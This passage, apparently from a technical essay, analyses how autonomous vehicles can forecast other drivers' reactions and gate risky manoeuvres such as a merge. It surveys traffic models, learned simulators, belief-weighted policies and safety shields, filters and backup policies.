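An engineer who doesn't have the other agent's program can write a simple policy instead. A common choice for traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which comes from Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

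dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The constant a is the car's maximum acceleration, and v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The exponent δ, usually 4, sets how abruptly the car stops accelerating as it nears that speed. The term (s\*/s)² makes the car brake when the actual gap s is much smaller than the desired gap s\*. The desired gap is a minimum distance s₀, plus a following distance that grows with speed (T is the time gap the driver likes to keep), plus an extra distance if the car is closing in on the car ahead. The constant b is a comfortable rate of braking.

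Suppose B is driving at 25 metres per second and would like to drive at 30. Let s₀ be 2 metres, T 1.5 seconds, a 1 m/s² and b 2 m/s². If the car ahead is 100 metres away and moving at the same speed, the desired gap is 39.5 metres and B speeds up gently, at 0.36 m/s². Now A merges 20 metres in front of B at 22 metres per second. The desired gap rises to 66 metres, and the formula makes B brake at 10.4 m/s², which is about the limit for a good car on a dry road, or beyond it. B could avoid reaching A by braking at only about 0.2 m/s². The IDM brakes much harder because its formula acts to restore the full following distance immediately. A human driver would probably ease off and let the gap grow.

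The IDM is fast, needs little data, and has constants that are easy to interpret. But Treiber and colleagues built it to explain the kinds of congestion they had found on German freeways. Their single-lane model reproduced all of them qualitatively when they varied one constant from place to place. A model that reproduces congestion patterns can still be wrong about how an individual driver responds to a merge.

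*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how IDM cars fail in more complicated scenes. The cars respond only to what is ahead of them in their lane. At a junction, one kept to the centre of its lane and moved into the path of the self-driving car, where a human would have steered slightly to one side. Another always took the right of way, because the formula did not treat the self-driving car as something to respond to. These cars adjust too little to the self-driving car. In the merge example, B reacts too reliably, because the IDM has no term for a driver who is looking at a phone. B always brakes once A is in front, so the estimated risk is close to 0 rather than 0.1. An engineer can correct this by making B ignore A in one rollout out of ten, but only if they know that drivers are distracted about that often.

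### A deliberate simplification

Some designers knowingly choose a cruder rule to save time. *CRAFT* trains driving programs in the CARLA simulator by scoring many candidate paths (up to 512 for one program) from each situation the car reaches, simulating each path for two seconds. The nearby vehicles follow a fixed schedule, whatever the checked car does. They keep their current controls for a short window, then ease off the throttle and brake progressively harder, reaching full braking sooner on the connecting lanes through a junction.

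Under this rule, if the other vehicle is behind the checked car, its scheduled braking may leave more room than a real driver would. If it is in front, the same braking leaves less room, and a harmless path may look dangerous.

*CRAFT* treats these scores as biased and corrects them with experience. After the scoring, the program drives one chosen path in CARLA, where the traffic is live, and receives penalties for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the road. The paper writes the true value of a path as

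true value = simulated score + remaining error

and uses the penalties to estimate the part of the error that matters most. The simulated score can help even if it is biased. For a given situation, subtracting it leaves less variation for the scarce real feedback to explain, provided that

Cov(true value, simulated score) > ½ Var(simulated score)

In other words, the score has to rise and fall with the truth, but it doesn't have to be right on average.

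That is good enough for training, but not for a gate. *CRAFT* compares the candidates in a situation only with one another, by subtracting their average score and dividing by their spread, so an error that raises every score by the same amount cancels out. When a gate compares the risk of one merge with a threshold of 0.05, the error remains, and the gate can't carry out the merge first to find the correction.

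### Models learned from recordings

A learned model doesn't need hand-written rules. Its designers train it on many recorded scenes to continue each one as the real drivers did. It can reproduce habits that no engineer thought to describe, such as edging sideways to let somebody through. Its weakness is that the recordings show how people responded to what the other cars did, while a preview is usually about an action those cars didn't take.

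Zhang and colleagues built ReactSim-Bench to measure this weakness. They selected recorded scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of driving data, and ran a planning program 16 times on each to get alternative paths for the self-driving car. Filters removed paths that stayed close to the recording, left the road or caused no conflict, and people checked the rest. In the test, the self-driving car follows its new path for eight seconds without reacting to the others, while the simulator under test controls everyone else. Of the 2,636 scenarios, 937 mainly change the car's speed, 900 its position across the road and 799 its direction.

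The selected scenarios require the other vehicles to react. When those vehicles replay their recordings instead, most scenarios end in a collision, and in 98.14% some vehicle comes within half a second of hitting the self-driving car. Zhang and colleagues then tested six learned models, all trained on the same 642,640 scenes. SMART, CATK and TrajTok predict one short movement after another, much as a language model predicts words. CTG and VBD are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into paths. MTR is an older kind of motion-forecasting model. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scenario that hit the self-driving car and were at fault. The last two columns come from a conventional realism test, in which the simulator also controls the self-driving car and is scored on how closely it matches the recording.

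| Simulator | At-fault collisions, car on new path | At-fault collisions, simulator drives the car too | Average position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.98 | – | – |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.08 | 2.55 |
| CATK | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

All the learned models do better than replay, most of them much better. But a model that matches the recording closely does not necessarily react well. CTG matched it more closely than MTR did but had four times as many collisions. SMART's position error was less than a third of MTR's, but they had nearly the same number of collisions (MTR had more near misses). CATK is a version of SMART with extra training, which improved its realism scores but did not improve its reactions.

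The three best models have more than ten times as many collisions when they no longer control the self-driving car. Zhang and colleagues convincingly explain that a simulator that moves every vehicle can keep them all from colliding, including the one that is supposed to be independent. Part of the increase must also come from the new paths, which people chose because they cause conflicts.

One of the cases in ReactSim-Bench is almost the same as the example of A and B. A self-driving car on a ramp joins the main road earlier than it did in the recording, so the car behind has to make room. In CATK, the car behind slows down too little and hits the self-driving car. In CTG, it stays close to its recorded path and also hits the self-driving car. In TrajTok, it slows in time. A preview of this merge would therefore show a crash if it used CATK or CTG, but not if it used TrajTok.

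How often the simulator checks what the self-driving car is doing also matters. If a model plans several steps for the other vehicles and carries them out before checking again, the simulated drivers in effect react slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that updating more than once a second generally improved the reactions, although for some models very frequent updates let small errors build up. In earlier work, however, models did better on a realism test when they updated less often than once every two seconds, so a developer who tunes a simulator for realism may make its drivers slower to react.

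These figures don't measure whether the simulated drivers respond as real ones would. The benchmark counts collisions, departures from the road and impossible movements, so a simulator in which everybody always makes way would score very well, but it would put the risk of A's merge at 0. Some of the collision avoidance also relies on driving that real cars can't do, or can do only in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues treat any acceleration or braking beyond 6 m/s² as infeasible, and SMART exceeded this limit in 9.74% of its steps, against 0.16% in the recordings. Some of the excess may be jitter from joining short movements together, but a preview should check whether B avoids the crash only by braking impossibly hard.

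### When a different model reverses the result

The choice of model can change which plan looks best. Peng and colleagues showed this with planners, the programs that choose a self-driving car's path. The nuPlan simulator gives each planner a score out of 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. In its standard test with reacting traffic, the other vehicles follow the IDM. Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM with a learned diffusion model for the vehicles most likely to affect the self-driving car, judging by distance, relative speed and heading. To save computing time, they had the rest replay their recorded movements.

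On a set of difficult scenarios, the ranking of two well-known planners reversed when IDM traffic was replaced with learned traffic. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, led Diffusion-Planner, a learned model, by 6.4 points in IDM traffic (75.19 to 68.83) but trailed it by 8.4 points in learned traffic (67.33 to 75.70). On a random set of scenarios, PDM-Closed led in both kinds of traffic, but its lead shrank from 8.4 points in IDM traffic to 2.2 in learned traffic.

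Peng and colleagues conclude, with some good evidence, that learned traffic gives the fairer test. Its mix of near misses and safe distances was closer to that of real traffic, and its vehicles moved in almost as many different ways as the recorded ones, while the IDM vehicles were more uniform. The recorded human drivers' own paths through the difficult scenarios scored 68.80 in IDM traffic, below PDM-Closed, but 85.85 in learned traffic. The lower score is unlikely to reflect how well people actually drive.

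But the human score favours the learned traffic from the start, because vehicles that imitate or replay a recording will fit in well with a driver from the same recording. Similarly, each planner did better in traffic that was built like itself. PDM-Closed uses the IDM to generate its plans, while Diffusion-Planner is a diffusion model with the same basic type of neural network as the learned traffic. The reversal is therefore clear evidence that the traffic model matters, but weaker evidence of which planner is better on a real road. If A's preview gives a low risk with one reasonable model of B and a high risk with another, the difference is a better guide to the preview's uncertainty than the sampling error within either model.

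### Judging responses that nobody recorded

No recording shows how other drivers would have responded to a changed path, so the evaluation of *ReactDrive*, a driving-video model, relied partly on human judges. When the car followed its recorded path, ReactDrive's generated vehicles matched the real ones more closely than those of five other video models did. When the researchers changed the path, 34 people compared pairs of videos showing the same scene and manoeuvre, one from ReactDrive and one from another model, without knowing which model had made which.

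The raters completed 623 of the 680 comparisons they received, and in 598 of them (96.0%) they preferred ReactDrive's version of how the surrounding vehicles reacted. The paper pools the five competitors, some of which barely followed the requested manoeuvre, so we can't tell how ReactDrive did against the strongest one. The raters also preferred ReactDrive's picture quality in 91.8% of comparisons, and clearer vehicles may have looked better behaved. The 96.0% doesn't measure how many of ReactDrive's reactions were right, since a wrong reaction could still win against a worse one.

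People can tell from a video when a car drives through another car or ignores an obvious danger. They can't tell from a single video whether 10% of drivers would have failed to brake, because B braking and B carrying on both look plausible. A preview needs these proportions, but *ReactDrive* can't currently supply them because its model of the other vehicles gives exactly one set of movements for each scene and manoeuvre. Repeated runs change the pictures but not the forecast movements. *ReactDrive* also bases its forecast on the whole planned manoeuvre, including the parts still to come, which risks the leak from conditional prediction described earlier.

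The paper also reports that its videos had the fewest apparent collisions after a change of path, at 0.26% of frames on one dataset compared with 0.47% for the strongest competitor. It presents this as an advantage, and the lower rate probably does reflect fewer vehicles appearing out of nowhere. But a low collision rate is useful in a safety check only if real drivers would also have avoided those collisions.

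### The assumption that others will yield

Mustafa and colleagues attribute the overconfidence mentioned earlier to the order of the calculation. A planner proposes a path, and the model then predicts how everyone else will adapt to it. This makes the checked car the leader and the others followers. Because the model predicts that other drivers will get out of the car's way, the planner chooses more aggressive paths.

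The selection effect in recorded merges, described earlier, can strengthen this expectation. Developers may then add to the bias by choosing the simulator with the fewest collisions.

A planner will also exploit the model's error about B by favouring the manoeuvres where that error matters most. Suppose A travels 3 metres per second slower than B, and B's driver isn't paying attention. If A merges 20 metres ahead, B takes nearly seven seconds to reach it, which gives A time to speed up or move back. If A merges 5 metres ahead, B reaches it in less than two seconds. In a model where B always brakes in time, both merges have a crash risk of 0, so a planner that minimises travel time will choose the 5-metre gap whenever that is faster.

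The on-ramp tests by Mustafa and colleagues fit this account. The planner whose forecasts did not respond to its path took an average of 11.5 seconds to merge. The two fastest planners let the other agents respond but considered either only their most likely reaction or only their reaction to the previous plan. They took 7.5 and 7.8 seconds and crashed most often. The full method took 8.3 seconds, less than a second longer than the fastest planners, and did not crash. The pattern was less clear in left turns across oncoming traffic. The three simpler planners that let the other agents respond crashed in 5% to 10% of runs, but they also got stuck in 10% to 30%, so they were not aggressive in every situation. There were so few runs that these differences are at most suggestive.

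The Überlingen collision was a similar failure, although it didn't involve a driver who had to give way. In both cases, the plan is safe if the other agent responds as expected, but the calculation leaves out what happens if it doesn't. Treating every other agent as hostile would remove the bias, but a car that plans for the worst possible response from everyone may never merge.

### Several policies weighted by belief

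A preview can avoid relying on one model of B by keeping several candidate policies, each weighted by the probability that B follows it. The running example already does this with its attentive and inattentive drivers. The method needs a list of policies and starting weights. Each policy predicts how B will behave before A commits, so the preview can use B's actual behavior in that period to learn about this particular driver. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the corresponding policy gave to what B did, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

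Suppose A switches on its indicator. Attentive drivers ease off within a second 80% of the time, and inattentive ones 5% of the time. If B eases off, the probability that its driver is inattentive falls to

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.007

If B doesn't, it rises to

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35

With a threshold of 0.05, the gate that initially blocked the merge would allow it after the first observation but still block it after the second.

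The method breaks down if B's real policy isn't on the list. Suppose B's driver is aggressive and speeds up to close the gap, which has a probability of 0.002 under the attentive policy and 0.01 under the inattentive one. The weights before rescaling are 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018 and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and after rescaling they are 64% and 36%. These look like ordinary beliefs, and the preview goes on to predict that B will most likely brake. Rescaling keeps the ratio between the weights but discards how small they were, so A misses the most useful thing it could have learned, that B's behaviour was very unlikely under both policies.

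Adding an aggressive policy to the list fixes this case, but no list will cover everything people do. The list would still lack a policy for a driver who is having a medical emergency or is about to turn off the road.

### Becoming less certain when the model fails

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a remedy that does not require a complete list. The robot tracks how well its model of a person has predicted that person's movements, and makes its forecasts more uncertain when the model has done badly.

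The method uses a standard model of a person who usually, but not always, chooses what seems best. Let Q(x, u) measure how good action u is for the person in situation x, given the goals that the robot thinks they have. The probability of each action is then

P(u | x, β) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))

where the sum runs over all the actions u′ the person could take. The number β controls how strongly the person's choices follow Q. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

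A low β may sound like a judgement that the person is irrational. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as a judgement about the model. The person may have perfectly good reasons that the robot's Q leaves out, and from the robot's side the result looks the same. The robot doesn't know β, so it keeps a belief about it and updates this belief after each observed action:

new b(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) × old b(β)

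where ∝ means that the new beliefs are rescaled to add up to 1.

In this example, B can brake (Q = 2), hold its speed (Q = 1) or speed up (Q = 0) when A starts to move over. β is either 3 (the model describes B well) or 0 (the model gives no information about B), with starting beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. If β is 3, B brakes with probability 0.950, holds its speed with probability 0.047 and speeds up with probability 0.002. If β is 0, each action has a probability of one third. The table shows the combined forecast for B's next action at the start and after A has seen one action.

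| What A has seen | Belief that β = 3 | B brakes | B holds speed | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| B brakes | 0.92 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| B holds speed | 0.36 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| B speeds up | 0.03 | 35% | 33% | 32% |

When B speeds up, A's forecast becomes almost flat. A is no longer confident that B will brake, which is enough to block the merge, even though the model includes no aggressive driver and A hasn't worked out why B sped up. With the list of two policies, the same observation left A believing that B would probably brake.

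The uncertainty also grows over the length of a rollout. Suppose each action raises B's speed by one metre per second, lowers it by the same amount, or leaves it unchanged, and the Q values stay the same. After four steps, the standard deviation of B's speed is about 0.5 metres per second if β is 3 and 1.6 if β is 0. So when the model has been failing, B could be in many more places, and A has to keep further away from all of them. When B behaves as predicted again, the probability assigned to a high β rises again and the forecast narrows.

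Fisac and colleagues combined these forecasts with a worst-case limit on how far a robot can stray from its planned path, which gave them a bound on the probability of a collision. They demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a person. The limit on straying is fairly reliable because it comes from the robot's physics, but the bound also depends on the forecasts of the person's movement being wide enough at the right time.

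That timing is the main weakness for a preview. Confidence in the model falls only after a poor prediction, and a driver looking at a phone may do nothing that the model predicts wrongly. On a clear road, attentive and inattentive drivers both stay in their lane at a steady speed. A could watch B for a minute, see every prediction come true, and become very confident in a model that predicts B will brake, without having tested whether B responds to a merging car. A learns more by indicating, or moving slightly towards the lane, than from a minute of watching, because attentive and inattentive drivers react differently.

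Widening the forecasts can also bring back the freezing robot problem. Waiting is the right response to one unpredictable driver, but in dense traffic, where the model may be somewhat wrong about everybody, it can leave A stuck. A model that predicts people more accurately is the better remedy there.

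## From predicted harm to a decision

If a preview predicts too much harm, the gate can reject or replace the action (a shield), change it as little as possible (a safety filter), or hand control to a trusted backup policy (runtime assurance). The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses these names, but many papers call all three designs "shields".

The simplest rule compares the estimated risk with a fixed threshold. One way to set the threshold is to weigh the harm of a crash against the delay from waiting. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, A should merge only if the risk is below 1 in 1,000, so the 10% risk in the example is far too high. This rule needs a credible probability, which requires knowing how often drivers like B fail to brake. Several gates are designed to work without that knowledge, and others are designed to keep the agent safe at later steps too.

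### Averaging over odd behaviour

Hart and Knoll simulate worlds in which one nearby car at a time accelerates at a fixed −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Their gate gives every world the same weight, so its average collision rate isn't the probability of a crash on the road. Suppose B is the only car nearby and A's merge ends in a crash unless B slows down. The average is then 2/3, no matter how likely B is to slow down. Averaging can also hide a specific danger. With five nearby cars there are 15 worlds, so if the learned program crashed only when the car in front braked, the average would be 1/15, and a gate with a threshold of 0.1 would still let it drive.

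A threshold of zero avoids this, because a single simulated collision is then enough to hand control to the backup policy. It also gave the best results. The learned program drove 76% of the time, the car reached its goal in 99.8% of episodes, and it never crashed. Hart and Knoll ran 250 episodes for each threshold, so by the 3/n rule the true crash rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. (The 99.8% is odd, since it would be 249.5 episodes out of 250.)

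Because the replaced cars don't react, the check tests whether the learned program can tolerate odd behaviour by other cars, but barely tests how those cars would respond to the program. The test is also fairly mild, since an acceleration of 2 m/s² over one second moves a car only one metre from where it would have been at constant speed. There is no formal guarantee. The good results depend on the backup policy not crashing while it stays in its lane, and on the cars that keep their own policies behaving in the preview as they do in reality. Both conditions are harder to meet on a real road. In the experiment, those cars behaved the same way in both because the preview was a copy of the simulated traffic.

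### How far the others must misbehave

Instead of choosing a few odd behaviours in advance, one can ask how bad the behaviour has to be before it causes a crash. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, re-simulate recorded drives while the other drivers misbehave with increasing intensity λ. The counterfactual safety margin is

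λ\* = the smallest λ for which P(collision | λ) > ε

where ε is a small probability that screens out freak results. They tried five kinds of misbehaviour: aggressive driving, slow reactions, ignoring stop signs and red lights, failing to see the car under test until it is close, and distraction. For distraction, λ is the time for which a driver receives no new information about the road. Unlike Hart and Knoll's replaced cars, a distracted driver does react eventually.

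Suppose B is travelling 3 m/s faster than A, and B's driver brakes at 2 m/s² once attentive. While braking, B closes another 2.25 metres before it matches A's speed. If A merges 20 metres ahead, B's driver can look away for (20 − 2.25) / 3 = 5.9 seconds without hitting A. If A merges 5 metres ahead, the margin is only 0.9 seconds. The margin distinguishes two merges that look equally safe in a model where B always brakes in time.

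To turn a margin of 5.9 seconds into a risk, A needs to know how often drivers look away for longer than that, and more misbehaviour must always mean more crashes. Zanardi and colleagues found that the second condition held on average over 100 episodes, but that extreme misbehaviour sometimes avoided a collision. Without data on drivers, A can only use the margin to rank actions. The ranking was sensible in their tests, since giving a simulated car a delay of 0.2 seconds or letting it see only 10 metres generally made its margins smaller.

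The method is meant partly for insurers and regulators, who may not have access to the car's policy. They can get a lower bound on the margin by replaying the car's recorded path, and an upper bound by computing the best reaction possible with perfect foresight. The lower bound holds only if the car's real reaction would have been at least as good as no reaction. That is usually plausible, but swerving into the next lane can be worse than carrying on.

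Scoring recorded drives in this way is different from checking actions, but a gate could require a minimum margin for every proposed action. However, ordinary driving leaves little room for misbehaviour. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) takes moments when one car is following another and calculates what would happen if the car in front braked while the follower took time to react. At the paper's central setting, 14.7% of these moments would have led to a collision. So would 14.3% of the moments that a standard measure rated safe because the cars were at least 1.5 seconds from contact. A gate that blocked every state in which such braking would cause a collision would reject about one in seven moments of normal following.

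*CounterScene* (2026) makes a more selective change. It identifies the vehicle whose yielding kept a recorded scene safe, then generates a version in which that vehicle doesn't yield. This is a good way to find out whose cooperation a manoeuvre depends on, but it doesn't measure how often such drivers refuse to cooperate. A gate that uses expected risk needs that frequency too.

### Blocking relative to the safest action

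A fixed risk threshold leaves an agent with no permitted action when every action exceeds it. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one available. In the paper, an agent moves through corridors that it shares with other agents and chooses a corridor at each junction. While the agent is on its way to a junction, the shield builds a model of the next few steps, including every move the other agents could make and its probability. For each corridor, it then computes the probability of a collision within those steps, assuming that the agent chooses as safely as it can from then on. The computation is exact, so there is no sampling error.

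The shield allows an action if

δ × risk(action) ≤ risk(safest action)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, only the safest action passes. If δ is 0.5, an action passes if its risk is at most twice the lowest. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck.

Because the rule compares risks by their ratio, it can allow a dangerous action and block a nearly safe one. If the safest action has a 40% risk and δ is 0.5, an action with a 70% risk passes. But if waiting has no risk, the gate blocks any merge that has even a tiny risk. In the example with the lorry that sheds its load, merging has a 14.5% risk and waiting has a 5% risk, so the merge passes only if δ is below about 0.34.

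Könighofer and colleagues tested the shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A program trained with the shield won about 96% of games and never lost through a collision, while one trained without it won 54%. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Computing risks only for the junctions that the agent reaches still saves a lot of work. An earlier method that computed everything in advance took about six hours to look 10 steps ahead on a comparable map.

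The guarantee depends on the model of the other agents, in which each agent chooses a corridor based only on its own position. The other snake's movements are therefore uncertain, but it does not react to the first snake. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative or hostile agents would need a richer model, which they argue would be harder to build but would hardly affect the shield's computation. That seems right in principle, but a richer model also has to track whatever the other agents respond to, which can make it much larger.

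### One action and the whole journey

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk of a trip. If every merge has a 5% risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 20 merges is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The relative rule has the same weakness. Its risk estimate assumes that the agent will choose the safest action at every later step, but the shield then allows riskier ones. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that shields of this kind therefore don't guarantee any overall level of safety.

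They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every safe policy alone. In a road version of their example, a traffic diversion sends a car down one of two roads with equal probability. On each road, the car can take a safe action or a reckless one that always ends in a crash, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one of the roads has a risk of exactly 50%, so it counts as safe. A policy that is reckless on both always crashes. When the car chooses the reckless action on the left road, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right one. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with a safe policy, and if it allows the action on both roads, it permits the policy that always crashes.

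Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything the agent would have done elsewhere, and allows a risky action only after the agent has taken enough safe ones. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a traditional shield, which blocks every action that could ever lead to harm. An optimistic shield assumes the best and adds up the risk taken so far. Once the total passes the limit, it allows only the safest actions. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. Their best option starts strict and adds permissions one at a time, checking after each one that the total risk stays within the limit. This keeps the guarantee and permits much more than the pessimistic shield, but the list of permissions can get very long.

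A shield that keeps no record of past risk is easier to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a shield and combines the two basic rules. The shield permits only actions that reach a minimum level of safety. If none do, it permits the actions whose safety is close to that of the safest one.

### Keeping a way out

Another kind of gate allows an action only if a backup policy could still bring the agent to safety afterwards, so it doesn't need the probability of harm. Roboticists call this model predictive shielding. The program simulates one step of the proposed action and then the backup policy, usually hard braking, until the robot has stopped. If the robot stops without hitting anything, the action goes ahead.

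Changing one robot's action can put another in danger. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) illustrate this in *MAMPS* with three robots. If all of them follow their learned policies, the middle one will hit an obstacle, so the gate makes it brake. The robot on its right, which was safe before, is now on course to hit it. The algorithm therefore checks again and makes the right-hand robot brake too. The left-hand robot can carry on as planned. If a further check changes no robot's action and the algorithm still hasn't found a safe combination, every robot brakes.

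A state is recoverable if every robot can brake from it and stop safely. The algorithm carries out a combination of actions only if the next state is recoverable. From a recoverable state, it can always find such a combination, because if every robot starts braking, the next state is also recoverable. This proves that robots that start in a recoverable state always remain in one.

In simulations with three or four robots and as many obstacles, no robot using MAMPS collided in any of the 500 episodes per setting. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policies alone were safe less than half the time. Robots also reached their goals far more often with MAMPS than with a simpler gate that made all of them brake whenever one was in danger.

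The guarantee assumes that the program knows exactly how every robot moves, that there is no randomness, that the robots begin in a recoverable state, and that one program controls them all. The last assumption does not hold for A and B. A can find that the merge is recoverable if both cars brake, but it can't make B's driver brake, and the driver won't brake if they aren't paying attention.

Later work has removed the need for central control. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes a method that gives each agent its own shield, which can rely on what the other shields guarantee. In one example, each car in a line must avoid hitting the one in front. Without assumptions about the other cars, no shield exists for the cars in the middle, because a car that is hit from behind loses control and may then hit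 the car in front. A shield does exist if each car can assume that the car behind won't hit it, and the shield of the car behind makes that assumption true. Computing small shields separately took seconds instead of hours, and the cars don't have to communicate. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, 2026) also derives a separate filter for each agent, starting from a rule for joint actions. Each filter uses only what its agent has observed. In a path-finding test, these filters substantially reduced collisions, though some were more conservative than others.

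*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) applies the idea to road traffic. The method simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and records the smallest safety margin, whether between two vehicles or between a vehicle and the edge of its lane. A filter then changes each vehicle's control as little as possible to limit how fast this margin shrinks from one step to the next. Many earlier filters limited only the next step, so they could reach a state in which even full braking was not enough to stay safe. Simulating until every vehicle has stopped prevents this. Each vehicle computes its own control after one exchange of positions, speeds and routes.

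On maps of a real roundabout and intersection, the filter prevented every collision that the learned policies would have caused. In recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies cut the median travel time by 14% compared with the human drivers, again without a collision. So a strong guarantee doesn't have to slow traffic. But Xu and colleagues assume that the vehicles move as the model predicts, that collisions are avoidable at the start, and that all the automated vehicles cooperate and communicate reliably without delay. The guarantee again doesn't cover B's driver, who doesn't broadcast a route or follow the filter, and A needs a preview for agents like this.

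These gates can also block good actions, because they evaluate an action by what would happen if the agent abandoned it immediately. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, describes this as a problem all three share. Suppose A can merge safely by matching B's speed and continuing, but B might run into A if A merged and immediately braked to a stop. A gate whose only backup policy is braking would reject the merge because of a manoeuvre A does not intend to make. A second backup policy, such as accelerating away from B, could solve the problem here.

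Finding a suitable backup policy can be difficult. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, search for one for each action. Their gate allows an action if it can find a way back to the previous state in simulation, assuming that the system can't return from an unsafe state. In a test with 300,000 random ten-step trajectories, the gate never accepted an unsafe action. It wrongly rejected about 264,000 actions when the system had to return very close to the earlier state, and about 28,000 when the system could be twice as far away.

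This works for one robot among fixed obstacles, in a simulator without randomness. Returning to an earlier state is harder among other agents, because the state includes them and A can't put them back. After a merge, A can return to its old lane, but B has already braked and the car behind may already have hit B.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses data to learn how the system moves, rather than assuming this is known in advance. Its method gives a probability of safety that allows for errors in the learned model. The method still needs to start with a backup policy and a set of states that this policy never leaves.

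### Worst case or expected case

If A has a set M of candidate models of B, it can combine them in two ways:

expected-case risk = Σ b(m) × P(harm | action, m)

worst-case risk = max over m in M of P(harm | action, m)

where b(m) is the probability that A gives to model m. In the running example, the expected-case risk of merging is 0.1 and the worst-case risk is 1.

The worst-case gate doesn't use the weights, so errors in them don't affect it. Its decision would be the same if 40% of drivers were inattentive instead of 10%. However, A never merges in front of B while an inattentive driver is on the list. The gate may also be unable to choose between merging and waiting. If the driver behind A might fail to notice A slowing down, waiting also has a worst-case risk of 1, and the gate doesn't account for which crash is more likely.

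The expected-case gate can compare them, and it allows actions that are usually harmless. But any error in the weights carries over into its estimate of expected harm. If the threshold is 0.15 and A estimates that 10% of drivers are inattentive, A merges, even if the true figure is 20%.

Recent shields take a position in between, treating events as random but assuming the worst about their probabilities, within limits that the data support. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts an interval around each estimated probability, wide enough to contain the true value with a stated confidence, and computes the shield from the worst values in those intervals. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of probabilities as a game in which an imaginary adversary may choose any of the permitted probabilities after every step,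 and the safety limit must hold whatever the adversary chooses.

If 20 of 200 observed drivers were inattentive, the true proportion is probably between about 6% and 14%, and A's gate should use 14%. With a threshold of 0.12, it would block the merge, while a gate that used the average of 10% would allow it. After observing 20,000 drivers with the same proportion, the interval would be about 9.6% to 10.4%, and both gates would allow the merge. The gate becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, which seems better for A than always assuming an inattentive driver. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also considers an optimistic shield, which would use the favourable end of the interval, 6% for the 200 drivers. That may be useful for an agent that needs to try things to learn, but it's hard to justify for a check on a public road.

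An interval accounts for a small sample, but not for data collected under different conditions from the action being checked. For the recorded merges discussed earlier, with 8 crashes in 728, a 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2%. If A commits to the merge whatever the other car does, the crash rate is five times the top of that interval. A worst-case gate doesn't help either if its set of possible behaviours leaves out what the other car actually does, such as accelerating into the gap.

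### Choosing the action with the lowest estimate

A planner usually previews several actions and proposes the one that looks best, so the estimated risk of the proposed action tends to be too low even if the model is perfect. Suppose A can choose between ten merges, each with a true crash risk of 5%, and runs 100 rollouts for each. An average of five rollouts per merge end in a crash, but the number varies by chance, and the merge with the fewest crashes has about two on average. So A picks a merge with an estimated risk of about 2%, although it's no safer than the others.

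The more actions A tries, the more likely it is that one passes the gate by luck. With a threshold of 3%, a merge with a true risk of 5% passes only if there are two crashes or fewer, which happens 12% of the time. If A tries ten such merges, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%.

**Fresh rollouts** are the simplest remedy. After choosing a merge, A discards the rollouts it used to choose and runs another 100. The new estimate is 5% on average, and the chance of passing is back to 12%. But A must not try the next merge whenever the gate blocks one, because if it goes through all ten, with new rollouts each time, the chance that one passes is 72% again. Making the final check larger helps more. With 1,000 fresh rollouts, a merge with a true risk of 5% gets an estimate below 3% less than once in a thousand times, so even ten attempts are fairly safe.

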